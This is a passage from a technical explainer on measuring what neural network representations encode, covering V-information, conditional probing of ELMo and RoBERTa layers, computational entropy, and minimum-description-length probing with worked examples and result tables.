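If the network's next layer computes the size of a + b, a linear observer of that layer can recover the full bit. The V-information for linear observers has risen from 0 to 1, while the mutual information has stayed at 1. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) argues that it is not a violation, because processing only makes existing information more usable. Both accounts agree that the inequality holds for mutual information but not for V-information.

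Processing a representation R can't increase its V-information if the observer could have done the processing itself. Suppose that for every f in V, the function that applies a transformation t and then f is also in V. Then the observer can achieve on R any loss it can achieve on t(R), so I_V(t(R)→Y) ≤ I_V(R→Y). An extra linear layer therefore never increases the information a linear probe can use, but an extra rectified layer can.

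Usable information can both rise and fall across the layers of a real network. Hewitt and colleagues measured how well linear-softmax probes predict a sentence's sentiment from the average of RoBERTa's word vectors. The conditional V-entropy was 0.643 bits at the embedding layer, before the words have affected one another. It fell to 0.462 bits at layer 7 and rose to 0.583 bits at layer 12, the last. A linear observer could therefore read sentiment more easily at layer 7 than at the embedding layer or the last layer.

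Two representations can also be equivalent to one observer and different to another. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) bases a theory of similarity on this fact. For example, the pairs (a, b) and (a, ab) determine each other, so an unlimited observer can do equally well with either, but a linear observer can tell whether a and b differ only from (a, ab).

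A low score for one observer therefore doesn't guarantee a low score for others. Xu and colleagues tested methods that train features to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from an adversary network. On three datasets, the methods worked against the class of adversary used in training, but other classes of network could still extract the attribute.

### Why the direction matters

Unlike mutual information, V-information usually depends on which variable is used to predict the other. Xu and colleagues give the example of one-way functions, which modern cryptography depends on. A program can compute such a function h quickly, but as far as anyone knows, no program can quickly reverse it. For an observer limited to fast programs, x has much more V-information about h(x) than h(x) has about x.

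V-information is asymmetric in the two-bit example too. A linear-softmax observer gets 0 bits about Y from the pair (a, b). In the other direction, the observer sees Y and forecasts which of the four pairs occurred. Without Y, the loss is 2 bits. With Y, the observer can rule out two pairs and assign 50 per cent to each of the others, which lowers the loss to 1 bit, so the V-information in this direction is 1 bit.

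Because V-information depends on the observer, it can also reveal an order that mutual information misses. Xu and colleagues used videos of two moving handwritten digits. Because the digits followed deterministic rules, every pair of frames had the same mutual information. Their algorithm could still recover the order of frames less than nine steps apart when the observer was PixelCNN++, a network that predicts images pixel by pixel.

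### Estimating V-information from data

The definitions use averages over all possible data, but a researcher has only a sample. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error. With N examples, and with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

|true − estimated V-information| ≤ 4C + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

B is a limit on the size of any log probability the family can produce. C is the family's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family can fit noise. If each of the N examples is given a random +1 or −1, C is the average strength of the match between these signs and the log losses of the function in V that matches them best. For typical families, C shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

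The estimate in this bound uses the same examples for fitting and scoring. A family rich enough to memorise any sample would therefore reach zero loss even on random labels, and the estimate would equal the label's full entropy. C stays large for such a family, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. Xu and colleagues also note that too simple a family may be unable to express the relationship between R and Y.

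The bound is loose even when C is small. With B = 5 bits, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the second term alone is 0.24 bits, twice the difference in usable information about sentiment between layers 7 and 12 of RoBERTa. Reducing that term to 0.024 bits would take a million examples. The bound is therefore useful for seeing how the error depends on the family and the sample size, but it is too loose to confirm small differences between layers.

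Estimates of V-information usually come with stronger guarantees than estimates of mutual information. Xu and colleagues point out that one common neural estimator of mutual information cannot return more than the logarithm of its batch size, and that the variance of another grows exponentially with the true value. For linear-Gaussian observers with bounded inputs and weights, the error bound on V-information depends on the norms of the vectors but not on their dimension.

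Researchers usually score the probe on new examples. Its expected loss there cannot be lower than H_V(Y|R), so poor training tends to make V-information look smaller than it is. Ethayarajh and colleagues saw this when they trained four language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. After ten passes through the data, the estimates were at their lowest, but accuracy on new examples had declined only slightly. The models began assigning lower probabilities to correct answers long before they started predicting wrong ones.

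Ethayarajh and colleagues also assume that the training and test data come from the same distribution, and that the sample is large enough for estimation error to be negligible. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) add in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* that training is not guaranteed to find the best function in families as large as language models. The V-information reported for these families therefore depends on both what the family could do and what a particular training run found.

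### V-information for a single example

V-information is an average over a dataset. Ethayarajh and colleagues split it into a score for each example, called pointwise V-information:

PVI(r→y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[r](y)

Here g is the best function in V without the input, and g′ is the best with it. The average score over the whole distribution is the V-information. A single score can be negative, which means the observer gave the correct label a lower probability with the input than without it.

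One dataset labels English sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. "Wash you!", labeled ungrammatical, scored −4.6 bits, which means that the version of BERT that had read the sentence gave that label about one twenty-fourth of the probability that the version without it did. Very low scores also helped identify incorrect labels. For a probe, the same calculation could show which words an observer can read a property from and which words mislead it.

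Frey and Ethayarajh used these scores to measure how much the text of a product listing on Etsy, an online marketplace, reveals about whether an AI agent would select the product. After the release of ChatGPT, the information a language model could use rose by 0.143 bits, while a study with human readers found little or no change.

### Computational entropy in cryptography

Cryptographers had defined entropy for limited observers decades earlier. Their standard example is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient program can distinguish from truly random bits with more than a negligible advantage. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that Andrew Yao's 1982 work gives an equivalent condition, which is that no efficient program can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing.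 Such generators are widely believed to exist, but nobody has proved it.

If a pseudorandom generator turns a 128-bit random seed into 1,000 bits, the output has at most 128 bits of Shannon entropy, because the seed determines it completely. An efficient observer who predicts the output one bit at a time still has a log loss of about 1 bit per prediction, or nearly 1,000 bits in total.

In 1999, Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby introduced a measure of this apparent randomness, now called HILL entropy after their initials. It uses min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of the most likely outcome. A distribution has at least k bits of HILL entropy if efficient programs can't distinguish it from some distribution with at least k bits of min-entropy. The generator's output has close to 1,000 bits of HILL entropy, because efficient programs can't distinguish it from 1,000 random bits.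 Another version, named after Yao, measures how far an efficient program can compress the data. *Entropic measures of quantum information* (2026) credits Barak and others with the first systematic study of these notions.

HILL entropy and V-entropy both increase when the observer has less computing power, but HILL entropy depends on whether the observer can distinguish two distributions, while V-entropy depends on how well the observer can predict. Cryptographers need guarantees against every efficient attack, so they consider every program below some limit on size or running time as a possible observer. A predictive family can be much smaller, such as the linear functions, and proving that V-information is zero for a linear observer requires no unproven assumption.

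Defining entropy by what an observer can distinguish can give a different value from defining it by what the observer can predict. *Fully Quantum Computational Entropies* (2025) defines a computational min-entropy by directly limiting an adversary who tries to learn about a system, which is closer to the approach of Xu and colleagues. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, this entropy differs from HILL entropy, and neither is always larger. *Computational relative entropy* (2025) finds a quantum gap like the pseudorandom generator's, where a state can have negligible entropy for an unlimited observer and still be impossible for a limited one to compress.

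### Learning a representation for a given observer

Dubois and colleagues ask which representation would be best for a given family of classifiers. In their game, Alice chooses the family, and Bob trains an encoder that supplies her with representations. Alice then picks any classifier in her family that fits the training data as well as possible.

The information bottleneck, an older method, would have Bob preserve mutual information with the label and discard mutual information with the input. Bob could then produce a representation too tangled for Alice's classifiers to use, and it would score as highly as one they can use.

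Dubois and colleagues' alternative, the decodable information bottleneck, uses V-information for both aims. The representation should have as much V-information as possible about the true label, so that some classifier in Alice's family does well. It should have as little as possible about arbitrary labels within a class, such as a random division of the cat pictures into two groups. If no classifier in the family can tell one cat from another, none can treat the training cats differently from new ones. Dubois and colleagues prove that when the true label is a function of the input, a representation that fully meets both aims gives every classifier Alice might choose the lowest achievable expected loss.

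One classifier learns the real labels, and three or four others with the same architecture learn arbitrary ones. Reversed training signals from these others push Bob's encoder to make the arbitrary labels harder to learn. In one comparison, the classifier was deliberately chosen to fit the training data but do as badly as possible on new data. Its log loss was 10.23 with no safeguard against overfitting, 1.90 with dropout and 1.41 with the new method.

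Alice's classifiers did best when Bob had trained the representation for networks of the same width as hers. When he had trained it for wider networks, her classifiers often couldn't separate the classes.

In another experiment, Dubois and colleagues trained 562 convolutional networks, a design for recognising images, and split each into an encoder and the layers after it. The observer's family V contained every function those later layers could compute with any weights. They measured how much V-information about arbitrary labels the encoder's output contained, and compared it with the gap between the network's accuracy on training and new images. The rank correlation was 0.47, against 0.39 for the best of four established measures. A larger family gave a slightly higher correlation of 0.48, so the result doesn't depend on matching the later layers' architecture exactly.

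### The missing chain rule

Shannon entropy obeys a chain rule. The uncertainty about two things together is the uncertainty about the first plus what remains about the second once the first is known, and the order makes no difference:

H(R) + H(Y|R) = H(Y) + H(R|Y)

V-entropy does not follow this rule in general, and the two bits are a counterexample. A linear observer who first predicts the pair (a, b) loses 2 bits, then loses another bit predicting Y, which is whether a and b differ, for a total of 3. If the observer predicts Y first, it loses 1 bit on Y and 1 bit on the pair, for a total of 2. An unlimited observer loses 2 bits in either order. As a practical example of this dependence on order, Finzi and colleagues point out that language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse.

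A collection of variables therefore has no single amount of V-entropy that a researcher could divide among them. *Fully Quantum Computational Entropies* discusses a more limited rule for leaks, which applies to HILL entropy. In some settings, leaking a few extra bits lowers the HILL entropy by at most that number, but the guarantees about the observer become somewhat weaker.

If the family accepts several inputs and can ignore any of them, V-information about one fixed property can be added up input by input. The V-information from the first input, plus the further fall in V-entropy when the observer also receives a second, equals the V-information from both. Hewitt and colleagues call this further fall conditional V-information.

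## How can one measure what a layer adds to what was already readable?

A probe on RoBERTa's embedding layer, where the words haven't yet affected one another, predicts part of speech with 90.8 per cent accuracy. A probe on the last layer reaches 96.9 per cent. To measure what the last layer adds, a researcher has to remove what a probe could already read from the embeddings. Hewitt and colleagues compare two ways of doing this, which can give very different answers.

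### Subtracting a baseline or sharing it

In the older method, baselined probing, a researcher trains one probe on the representation R and another on a baseline B, such as the word's embedding, and subtracts the second score from the first. If the score is the negative of the log loss, the result estimates a difference between two amounts of V-information:

baselined = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|R) = I_V(R→Y) − I_V(B→Y)

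In conditional probing, both probes receive the baseline. The input to one is B and R joined into a single long vector. The input to the other is B joined to a vector of zeros, which stands for not seeing R. The difference between their scores estimates conditional V-information:

conditional = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,R) = I_V(R→Y|B)

Subtracting the first formula from the second shows when the methods disagree:

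conditional − baselined = H_V(Y|R) − H_V(Y|B,R) = I_V(B→Y|R)

The right-hand side is what the baseline would add for an observer who already has the representation. It measures what the observer could read from the baseline but can no longer read from the layer. Only baselined probing deducts this loss from the layer's score. Because the loss can't be negative, the conditional score is always at least as high as the baselined score, apart from estimation error.

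For example, suppose 80 per cent of the words in a text are unambiguous, split evenly between nouns and verbs. The other 20 per cent are words like "love", which are nouns half the time. An observer who knows only the word loses 1 bit on each ambiguous word and nothing on the rest, or 0.2 bits on average. Now suppose a layer stores +1 for an ambiguous word used as a noun, −1 for one used as a verb, and 0 for every unambiguous word. An observer who sees only this number loses 0.8 bits on average.

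Baselined probing gives this layer 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 bits, even though the layer determines the answer in every case where the word does not. An observer with both the word and the number predicts with almost no loss, so conditional probing gives 0.2 bits. Hewitt and colleagues use a layer like this to explain why they condition on the baseline.

The methods also disagree about the two independent bits a and b, where Y is whether they differ. Let a be the baseline and b the representation. Neither bit alone gives any information about Y, so subtraction gives 0 for every observer. If the observer already has a, then b adds 1 bit of information about Y for the observer with two hidden units, but 0 bits for a linear observer, which cannot compute whether a and b differ. Giving the observer the baseline therefore corrects the subtraction, but the result still depends on the choice of V.

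Conditional V-information can also be positive when conditional mutual information is zero. If R is a function of B, an observer with unlimited computing power could compute R from B and would gain nothing from seeing R. But if the baseline is the pair (a, b) and the layer computes their product ab, a linear observer gains the full bit.

The "gain" that Pimentel and colleagues calculated for BERT over fastText has the form of a conditional mutual information. Hewitt and colleagues point out that the procedure is still baselined probing, since it trains a separate probe on each representation, which is why the gain could be negative in some languages. With perfect probes, baselined and conditional probing would agree, because if a BERT vector determines its word, the word's own vector adds no information.

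### V-information with several inputs

V-information originally had one input, and the null value ∅ stood for not seeing it. With several inputs, optional ignorance would need a separate condition for each set of unseen inputs, and each added input doubles the number of sets. Hewitt and colleagues therefore drop ∅ and replace any input the observer doesn't see with a constant.

Their version of optional ignorance takes any function in V and fixes the values of the inputs the observer doesn't see. V must also contain a function that makes the same forecasts from the seen inputs, whatever values the unseen inputs take. This condition ensures that conditional V-information is never negative, and linear probes and ordinary MLPs meet it. For a single input, the new definition gives the same values as the old one.

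### Results for ELMo and RoBERTa

Hewitt and colleagues applied both methods to ELMo and RoBERTa, using the embedding layer as the baseline and linear-softmax probes as the observer. The five properties were coarse part of speech, finer English part-of-speech tags, each word's grammatical dependency label, named entities and sentiment.

ELMo has an embedding layer followed by two LSTM layers. Hewitt and Liang had suspected that the first LSTM layer looks better for part of speech partly because a probe can identify the word more easily from it. The table gives the results in bits:

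| Property | Baselined, layer 1 | Baselined, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, fine | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For coarse part of speech, conditioning raises the second layer from 0.16 to 0.20 bits and halves its gap with the first layer. The suspicion was therefore largely right here, although the first layer stays slightly ahead, whereas selectivity had put the second layer ahead. For dependency labels, the gap shrinks only from 0.18 to 0.13 bits, so most of the first layer's advantage comes from something else.

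RoBERTa has twelve layers after the embeddings, which makes the trend easier to see. These figures for coarse part of speech, in bits, come from subtracting the V-entropies that Hewitt and colleagues report:

| Layer | Baselined | Conditional | Lost from the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.191 | 0.195 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.219 | 0.227 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 0.207 | 0.228 | 0.021 |
| 12 | 0.175 | 0.220 | 0.045 |

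Judging by the baselined scores, RoBERTa's contribution to part-of-speech information falls by a fifth between layers 4 and 12, but the conditional scores hardly change. Over those layers, a linear observer mostly loses information that the embedding already provided and can still read the information that RoBERTa added from context.

The other properties behave differently. Between the same two layers, usable information about dependency labels falls by 0.119 bits without conditioning and by 0.089 bits with it. Conditioning makes almost no difference for named entities and sentiment, so the decline in usable information about sentiment in the late layers isn't just a loss of information about individual words.

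Small differences in these results are not reliable. For sentiment at layer 4, the probe with both inputs had a loss of 0.549 bits, and the probe without the embedding had 0.545. An extra input can't increase the lowest possible loss, so the higher loss must come from training or from the limited data. The models date from 2018 and 2019, and the pattern across layers may differ in today's much larger language models.

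### The family as a hypothesis

Hewitt and colleagues deliberately avoid naming a correct V. They treat V as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property, so it can be more specific than "linear". They cite Hewitt and Manning's 2019 proposal that a sentence's grammatical tree appears in the squared distances between word vectors after a linear transformation. Later researchers tried hyperbolic distances and an attention-style comparison of vectors.

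On this view, V-information is most useful for finding surprisingly simple relationships between a representation and a complex property. A high conditional score supports the proposed form of encoding, and a low score counts against it.

### Floors and ceilings

The amount a layer can add also depends on how much information the baseline leaves out. Garg shows this with the small transformers that combine the results of imaginary studies. The baseline was the sampling variance reported for each study, and the property to be predicted was the total weight the studies should receive. This weight depends both on those variances and on how much the true effects differ between studies, which the transformer has to infer from the results.

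When Garg changed the kind of data, the conditional gain in R² for a linear probe fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The headroom for linear methods, which is the distance between the floor and the ceiling, also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the gain was about 95 per cent of the headroom on both kinds of data.

Headroom can shrink because the floor rises or because the ceiling falls. The floor rises if the property stops depending on the hidden variable that the model must infer. The ceiling falls if the data contain less information about that variable, and this was the main cause here.

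Garg's main score, the share of headroom recovered, is baselined probing divided by the headroom, because its probe sees only the representation. The score can understate what the representation adds if the representation has lost part of the baseline. Garg also defines a conditional version, in which the probe receives both the representation and the baseline. With perfect probes, the conditional version is never lower than the main score. In the experiment with linear probes, the two versions differed by at most two percentage points.

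For the published language-model studies, Garg built most of the floors from counts of short strings of letters or words in the input. In principle, such counts can hold as much information as the text itself. The floor is instead the best score that a set of standard methods could learn from the counts using the probe's own training data, so it too belongs to a limited observer. Scores for places are R² and the others are accuracies:

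| Property | Floor | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 (Llama 2 7B), 0.91 (70B) |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 (7B), 0.36 (70B) |
| Truth of Spanish–English translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 (13B and 70B) |
| Age of the user in a conversation | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The probes for places worldwide recover 70 and 77 per cent of the headroom, with the ceiling set at 1. Place names in New York City often include boroughs and numbers, and neither probe clearly beats the floor there. The truth probes do far better than wording alone, because word patterns from number comparisons don't help with translations. The conversations used to test for the user's age were written to reveal it, so the result can't show whether the model represents the user's age.

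The Othello study gives a practical example of the two-bit problem. Placing a disc in Othello can flip some of the opponent's discs to the other colour. The network learned from lists of moves, and researchers probed it for the state of each square. Garg's floor is based on who placed each disc and when, without computing the flips.

With linear probes throughout, adding the network's hidden state to this baseline changed accuracy from 76.8 to 76.7 per cent when the labels were black, white and empty. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, accuracy rose from 80.8 to 98.9 per cent. A disc's colour depends on both whether it belongs to the player about to move and which colour that player has. As with a and b, a linear observer can't combine these two facts, even if it can read each separately.

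### Comparing two representations

The baseline can also be a layer of another network. Almudévar and Ortega call two representations Z₁ and Z₂ functionally similar for a property if neither adds usable information to the other:

I_V(Z₂→Y|Z₁) = I_V(Z₁→Y|Z₂) = 0

They connect this definition to model stitching, in which a researcher sends one network's representation, Z₁, through a small trained map, the stitcher, and into the later layers of a second network, whose own representation is Z₂. Suppose the observer must use those later layers exactly as trained, feeding them either Z₂ directly or Z₁ through a stitcher. The conditional V-information from Z₂ given Z₁ is the loss with the best stitcher minus the second network's own loss, or zero if the stitched network does better. A good stitcher in one direction isn't enough to show that the two representations contain the same usable information,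 because Z₁ might contain everything in Z₂ and more.

A stricter comparison measures how well each representation can be reconstructed from the other. For observers that predict with a fixed variance, Almudévar and Ortega measure this by R² and use the lower of the two values as the similarity score. Their derivation assumes that an observer given the original input has no uncertainty about Z₂, because the input determines Z₂. This holds for an unlimited observer, but a linear observer generally can't compute a deep layer from the input. For limited observers, it is therefore safer to interpret the score as reconstruction accuracy than as exact conditional V-information.

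Almudévar and Ortega tested the theory on 58 image classifiers and 12,459 pairs of layers. They reconstructed one layer from another with rotations and reflections only, then also allowed a change of scale, then allowed any linear map plus a constant. Each larger family of maps gave higher similarity for every pair.

They also compared their score for the middle family with established measures of similarity. In MLPs, the score explained 94 per cent of the variance in centred kernel alignment, which compares how the two layers arrange the same inputs relative to one another, and 65 per cent of the variance in SVCCA, which keeps only the strongest directions in each layer.

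When two layers had nearly perfect reconstruction scores, stitching almost always preserved at least 95 per cent of the second network's accuracy. But stitching often worked for pairs with low reconstruction scores too, since two layers can share the information a task needs and differ in everything else. None of the networks was a transformer, and the comparisons didn't mix MLPs with convolutional networks.

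## How does minimum-description-length probing count the effort of finding a readout?

V-information depends on the best function in a family, regardless of how many examples it takes to find that function. Voita and Titov proposed a score that includes the effort of finding it. The score is the number of bits needed to send someone the labels, including the bits needed to convey the probe. It is based on the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, summarise the principle as the view that the shortest description of some data is also its best explanation.

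### The transmission game

A sender has representations r₁, …, rₙ and their labels y₁, …, yₙ. A receiver has only the representations. The sender wants to transmit the labels exactly, in as few bits as possible.

If both parties already had the same probe p, the labels would take about

−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|rᵢ)

bits, which is the probe's total log loss. A better probe therefore gives a shorter message. With no probe at all, a choice among K labels takes log₂ K bits each time.

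But the receiver doesn't have the probe, so the message also has to convey it, directly or indirectly. The codelength is the total length of the message. Voita and Titov compute it with two codes.

### The variational code

The sender could train a probe, send its weights, and then send the labels. In Voita and Titov's main experiment, the probe has two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and about two million weights. At 16 bits per weight, sending the weights would take 33 million bits, while sending the labels of the 950,028 training words without any probe takes only 5.2 million.

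Most of those 33 million bits are wasted, because the probe would work just as well if many of its weights were slightly different. The variational code avoids this waste as follows.

1. The two parties agree in advance on a prior α, a probability distribution over the weights.
2. The sender trains a second distribution β over the weights. It is narrow for weights that need a precise value and wide for the others.
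3. The sender draws one setting θ from β and sends it with a code based on α. If each of the m weights has precision ε, this takes −log₂(α(θ)εᵐ) bits.
4. Drawing θ used up −log₂(β(θ)εᵐ) random bits. Once the receiver has all the labels, they can repeat the sender's training, reconstruct β and work out which random bits the sender used. The sender could have used a second message in place of those bits, so they count as a refund.
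5. The net cost is log₂(β(θ)/α(θ)), and the precision has cancelled out. The average of this over β is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(β‖α), which measures how far β is from the prior.

Adding the cost of the labels gives

variational codelength = KL(β‖α) + E[ −Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|rᵢ) ]

where E is the average over weights θ drawn from β. Training minimises the whole sum.

For example, suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the probe needs this weight to be 2, give or take 0.1, the weight adds 5.5 bits to the description length. If the probe doesn't need the weight, β can stay equal to the prior and the weight adds nothing. Voita and Titov use a prior that favours weights of zero, so training also removes whole units that save fewer bits in encoding the labels than their weights add.

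### The online code

The second code never sends any weights. The parties agree on the probe's architecture, its learning algorithm and its random seed, and divide the data into blocks. The sender transmits the first block of labels at log₂ K bits each. Both parties then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses it to encode the next one. Before each further block they retrain on everything sent so far. If the blocks end at t₁, t₂ and so on, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels, then

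online codelength = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels of block i+1 | their representations)

This invented example has 800 words, four equally common tags and two layers, A and B. Losses are in bits per word.

| Block | Words | Loss, layer A | Bits, layer A | Loss, layer B | Bits, layer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.6 | 60 | 1.6 | 160 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.3 | 60 | 1.0 | 200 |
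| 4 | 400 | 0.2 | 80 | 0.4 | 160 |
| Total | 800 | | 400 | | 720 |

Suppose a probe trained on all 800 words reaches a loss of 0.2 bits on each layer, and no function in the family does better. The V-information is then 1.8 bits for both layers. The codelengths differ because the probe on layer B needs more examples to reach that loss.

Voita and Titov estimate the model's share of an online code by subtracting the final probe's loss on all the data from the code's total length. Here that loss is 160 bits for both layers, which leaves 240 bits for layer A and 560 for layer B.

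### Codelengths for ELMo

Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which every word has a random but fixed tag. They used ELMo's embedding layer (layer 0) and its two LSTM layers. Codelengths are in kilobits:

| Layer | Labels | Accuracy (%) | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Part of speech | 93.7 | 163 | 173 |
| 0 | Random tags | 96.3 | 267 | 302 |
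| 1 | Part of speech | 97.5 | 85 | 96 |
| 1 | Random tags | 91.9 | 470 | 515 |
| 2 | Part of speech | 97.3 | 103 | 115 |
| 2 | Random tags | 89.4 | 612 | 717 |

In layer 1, the probe is only 5.6 percentage points less accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the variational code is 5.5 times as long. Part of this contrast comes from comparing accuracies instead of error rates, which differ by a factor of about three (8.1 against 2.5 per cent). The rest comes from the extra bits needed to describe the probe for random tags.

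The receiver can't guess a random tag. If a text has 20,000 different words and each tag has an entropy of 4 bits, the tags add 80,000 bits to the message on average, however good the representation is. Accuracy doesn't reflect these bits, because the probe has memorised the tags before the test. Real parts of speech follow patterns that many words share, so a small probe can learn them from few examples. The variational code reduced the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for part of speech, but only to 272 and 260 for random tags.

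At layer 0, accuracy is higher for the random tags, and only codelength ranks the two tasks as expected. The code for the random tags also gets longer with each layer, although the tags are the same. This fits the earlier observation that a word's identity is harder to read from ELMo's higher layers.

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version whose weights above the embeddings were random, on a larger set of part-of-speech labels. The variational code was 483 kilobits for the embeddings, 273 for the random network's first layer and 209 for the trained network's first layer. Random mixing of neighbouring words therefore provides about three-quarters of the trained layer's saving over the embeddings. The variational and online codes ranked the two networks differently in one case, which used the second layer to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The variational code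 was slightly shorter for the random network (54.3 against 56.8 kilobits), while the online code was shorter for the trained one (55 against 65).

### Does the choice of probe stop mattering?

Voita and Titov argue that codelength makes it unnecessary to search for the right probe settings. They repeated the control-task experiment with ten probes, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units each. For part of speech, the variational codelength was 82 to 85 kilobits in layer 1 and 99 to 103 in layer 2, so layer 1 always had the shorter code. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for random tags than for real ones in eight of the ten settings, but the code for random tags was always longer.

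Codelength was also steadier than accuracy when only the random seed changed. Layer 1 had the higher part-of-speech accuracy with one seed (97.48 against 97.31 per cent), and layer 2 had the higher accuracy with another (97.48 against 97.38). The codelengths of the two layers remained clearly different.

The code for random tags was less stable, ranging from 468 to 648 kilobits in layer 1. The sizes of the trimmed probes suggest that the smallest probes lacked the capacity for this task. Random tags take hundreds of units per hidden layer, and the smallest probes had too few, so their accuracy fell to about 82 per cent. Part of speech takes only a few dozen units per hidden layer, so nearly all ten probes had more than enough, and the variational code removed the excess. Codelength is therefore insensitive to capacity beyond what the task needs, but it still depends on whether the probe has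 enough.

The code length also depends on the kind of function the probe can compute, and all ten probes were MLPs. In the earlier example with two bits, a linear probe cannot tell whether the bits differ, so its online code would use at least 1 bit per label on average, however much data it received. If an MLP learned the rule, its code would fall towards zero bits per label. V-information requires the same choice between these two families.

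The number of bits also depends on the prior. The weight that took 5.5 bits to encode under a prior centred on zero would take none under a prior with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Grünwald and Roos describe several versions of MDL, and each requires the user to supply something, such as a prior or an estimator.

The online code has no explicit prior, but the learning algorithm plays the same role. Suppose the sender encodes a series of nouns and verbs and predicts each from the proportions so far. After two nouns, the estimated probability of a verb is zero, so encoding a verb would take infinitely many bits. Grünwald and Roos recommend smoothing, such as estimating the probability of a noun as (nouns so far + ½)/(words so far + 1). The series noun, noun, verb then has probability ½ × ¾ × ⅙ = 1/16 and takes 4 bits. They point out that this online code is identical to a Bayesian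 code with Jeffreys' prior.

### Dataset size and surplus description length

Codelength also grows with the size of the dataset. In the invented example, suppose the sender transmits a million labels in total, at 0.2 bits each after the first 800. Layer A then takes 200,240 bits and layer B takes 200,560. The gap is still 320 bits, but it is now a negligible part of the total. Codelength therefore mostly measures the effort of learning when there are few labels and the final loss when there are many.

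Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, showed that the amount of data can reverse the ranking of two representations. In one example, the label depends on whether the sum of some of d input bits is odd or even. One representation gives the correct label with occasional random errors, and the other gives the raw bits. The noisy label allows good predictions immediately, but some errors always remain. The raw bits don't help at first, but after slightly more than d examples, a learner that solves systems of equations can recover the rule exactly. The noisy label therefore gives a shorter code than the raw bits on small datasets but a longer one on large datasets.

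They propose fixing a target loss ε instead of a dataset size. Let L(i) be the average loss of a probe trained on i examples. Surplus description length (SDL) adds up the loss above the target:

SDL(ε) = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε)

Once the probe has reached the target, more data adds nothing to the sum. In the invented example with ε = 0.2, the SDL is 240 bits for layer A and 560 bits for layer B, which in each case equals the model's share of the online code. A second measure, ε sample complexity, is the number of examples the probe needs to reach the target.

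Whitney and colleagues applied these measures to part of speech in ELMo. Apart from the numbers of examples, the figures are in nats:

| Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codelength, 461 examples | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| Codelength, 474,838 examples | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
| SDL, ε = 0.1 | over 40,882 | 2,765 | 7,070 |
| Examples needed for a loss of 0.1 | over 474,838 | 237,967 | 474,838 |

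The embedding layer has the shortest code with 461 examples, but by far the longest with a thousand times as many. The small sample gives only lower bounds on surplus description length (SDL), so the researcher can tell that there is too little data to decide.

The researcher now also has to choose the target, and Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that their measures still depend on the learning algorithm. The example with odd and even sums shows how strong this dependence can be. Finzi and colleagues cite a proof by Ran Raz that a learner whose memory grows more slowly than the square of the number of bits needs exponentially many examples to learn such a rule. The same representation can therefore require few examples for a learner that solves equations and extremely many for another.

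### A probe as a Bayesian learner

In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell make the amount of data part of the definition of information. Their observer is an agent with a family of possible predictions and a prior over them, which it updates on a dataset d of N examples. The information it then gets from a representation R about a label Y is

I(R→Y | d) = H(Y | d) − H(Y | R, d)

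where each H is the agent's expected log loss on new data. Their agents start with the same forecast whether or not they see the representation, so the information is zero when N is zero. As N grows, and under certain technical conditions, it approaches the V-information for the agent's family. V-information is therefore the end of a learning curve, and the curve shows how quickly the agent gets there.

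This information can be negative. When the agent had seen very few examples, it predicted English grammatical dependency labels worse with vectors from BERT and similar models than with label frequencies alone. FastText's smaller vectors helped even then. Pimentel and Cotterell explain that a weak prior lets the agent overfit long vectors. They approximated the agent with MLPs trained by gradient descent, with weight decay as the prior, so changing the weight decay could change the early part of the curve.

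The learning curves also cast doubt on the argument in *Pareto Probing* that predicting part of speech is too easy a task to distinguish between representations. Pimentel and Cotterell answer that the task is hard when the agent has few examples, and that it then distinguishes between the models.

They also criticise SDL. If the target is the lowest possible loss, SDL equals the information the agent gains from the data about its own parameters, which grows without limit as the parameters become more precise. The growth can be very slow. In an example from Grünwald and Roos, one unknown probability adds ½ log₂ n bits, to within a constant, to the code length for n examples, so going from a thousand examples to a million adds only about 5 bits. Setting the target slightly above the lowest possible loss solves the problem, because a learner that keeps improving passes it after finitely many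 examples.

### Describing a readout and discovering it

Voita and Titov take the agreement between their two codes as evidence that a small probe and a small training set both reflect the strength of the pattern linking representations to labels. The codes don't always have to agree. Suppose a layer stores one of two equally common labels, encrypted with the same 128-bit key every time but with fresh random padding.

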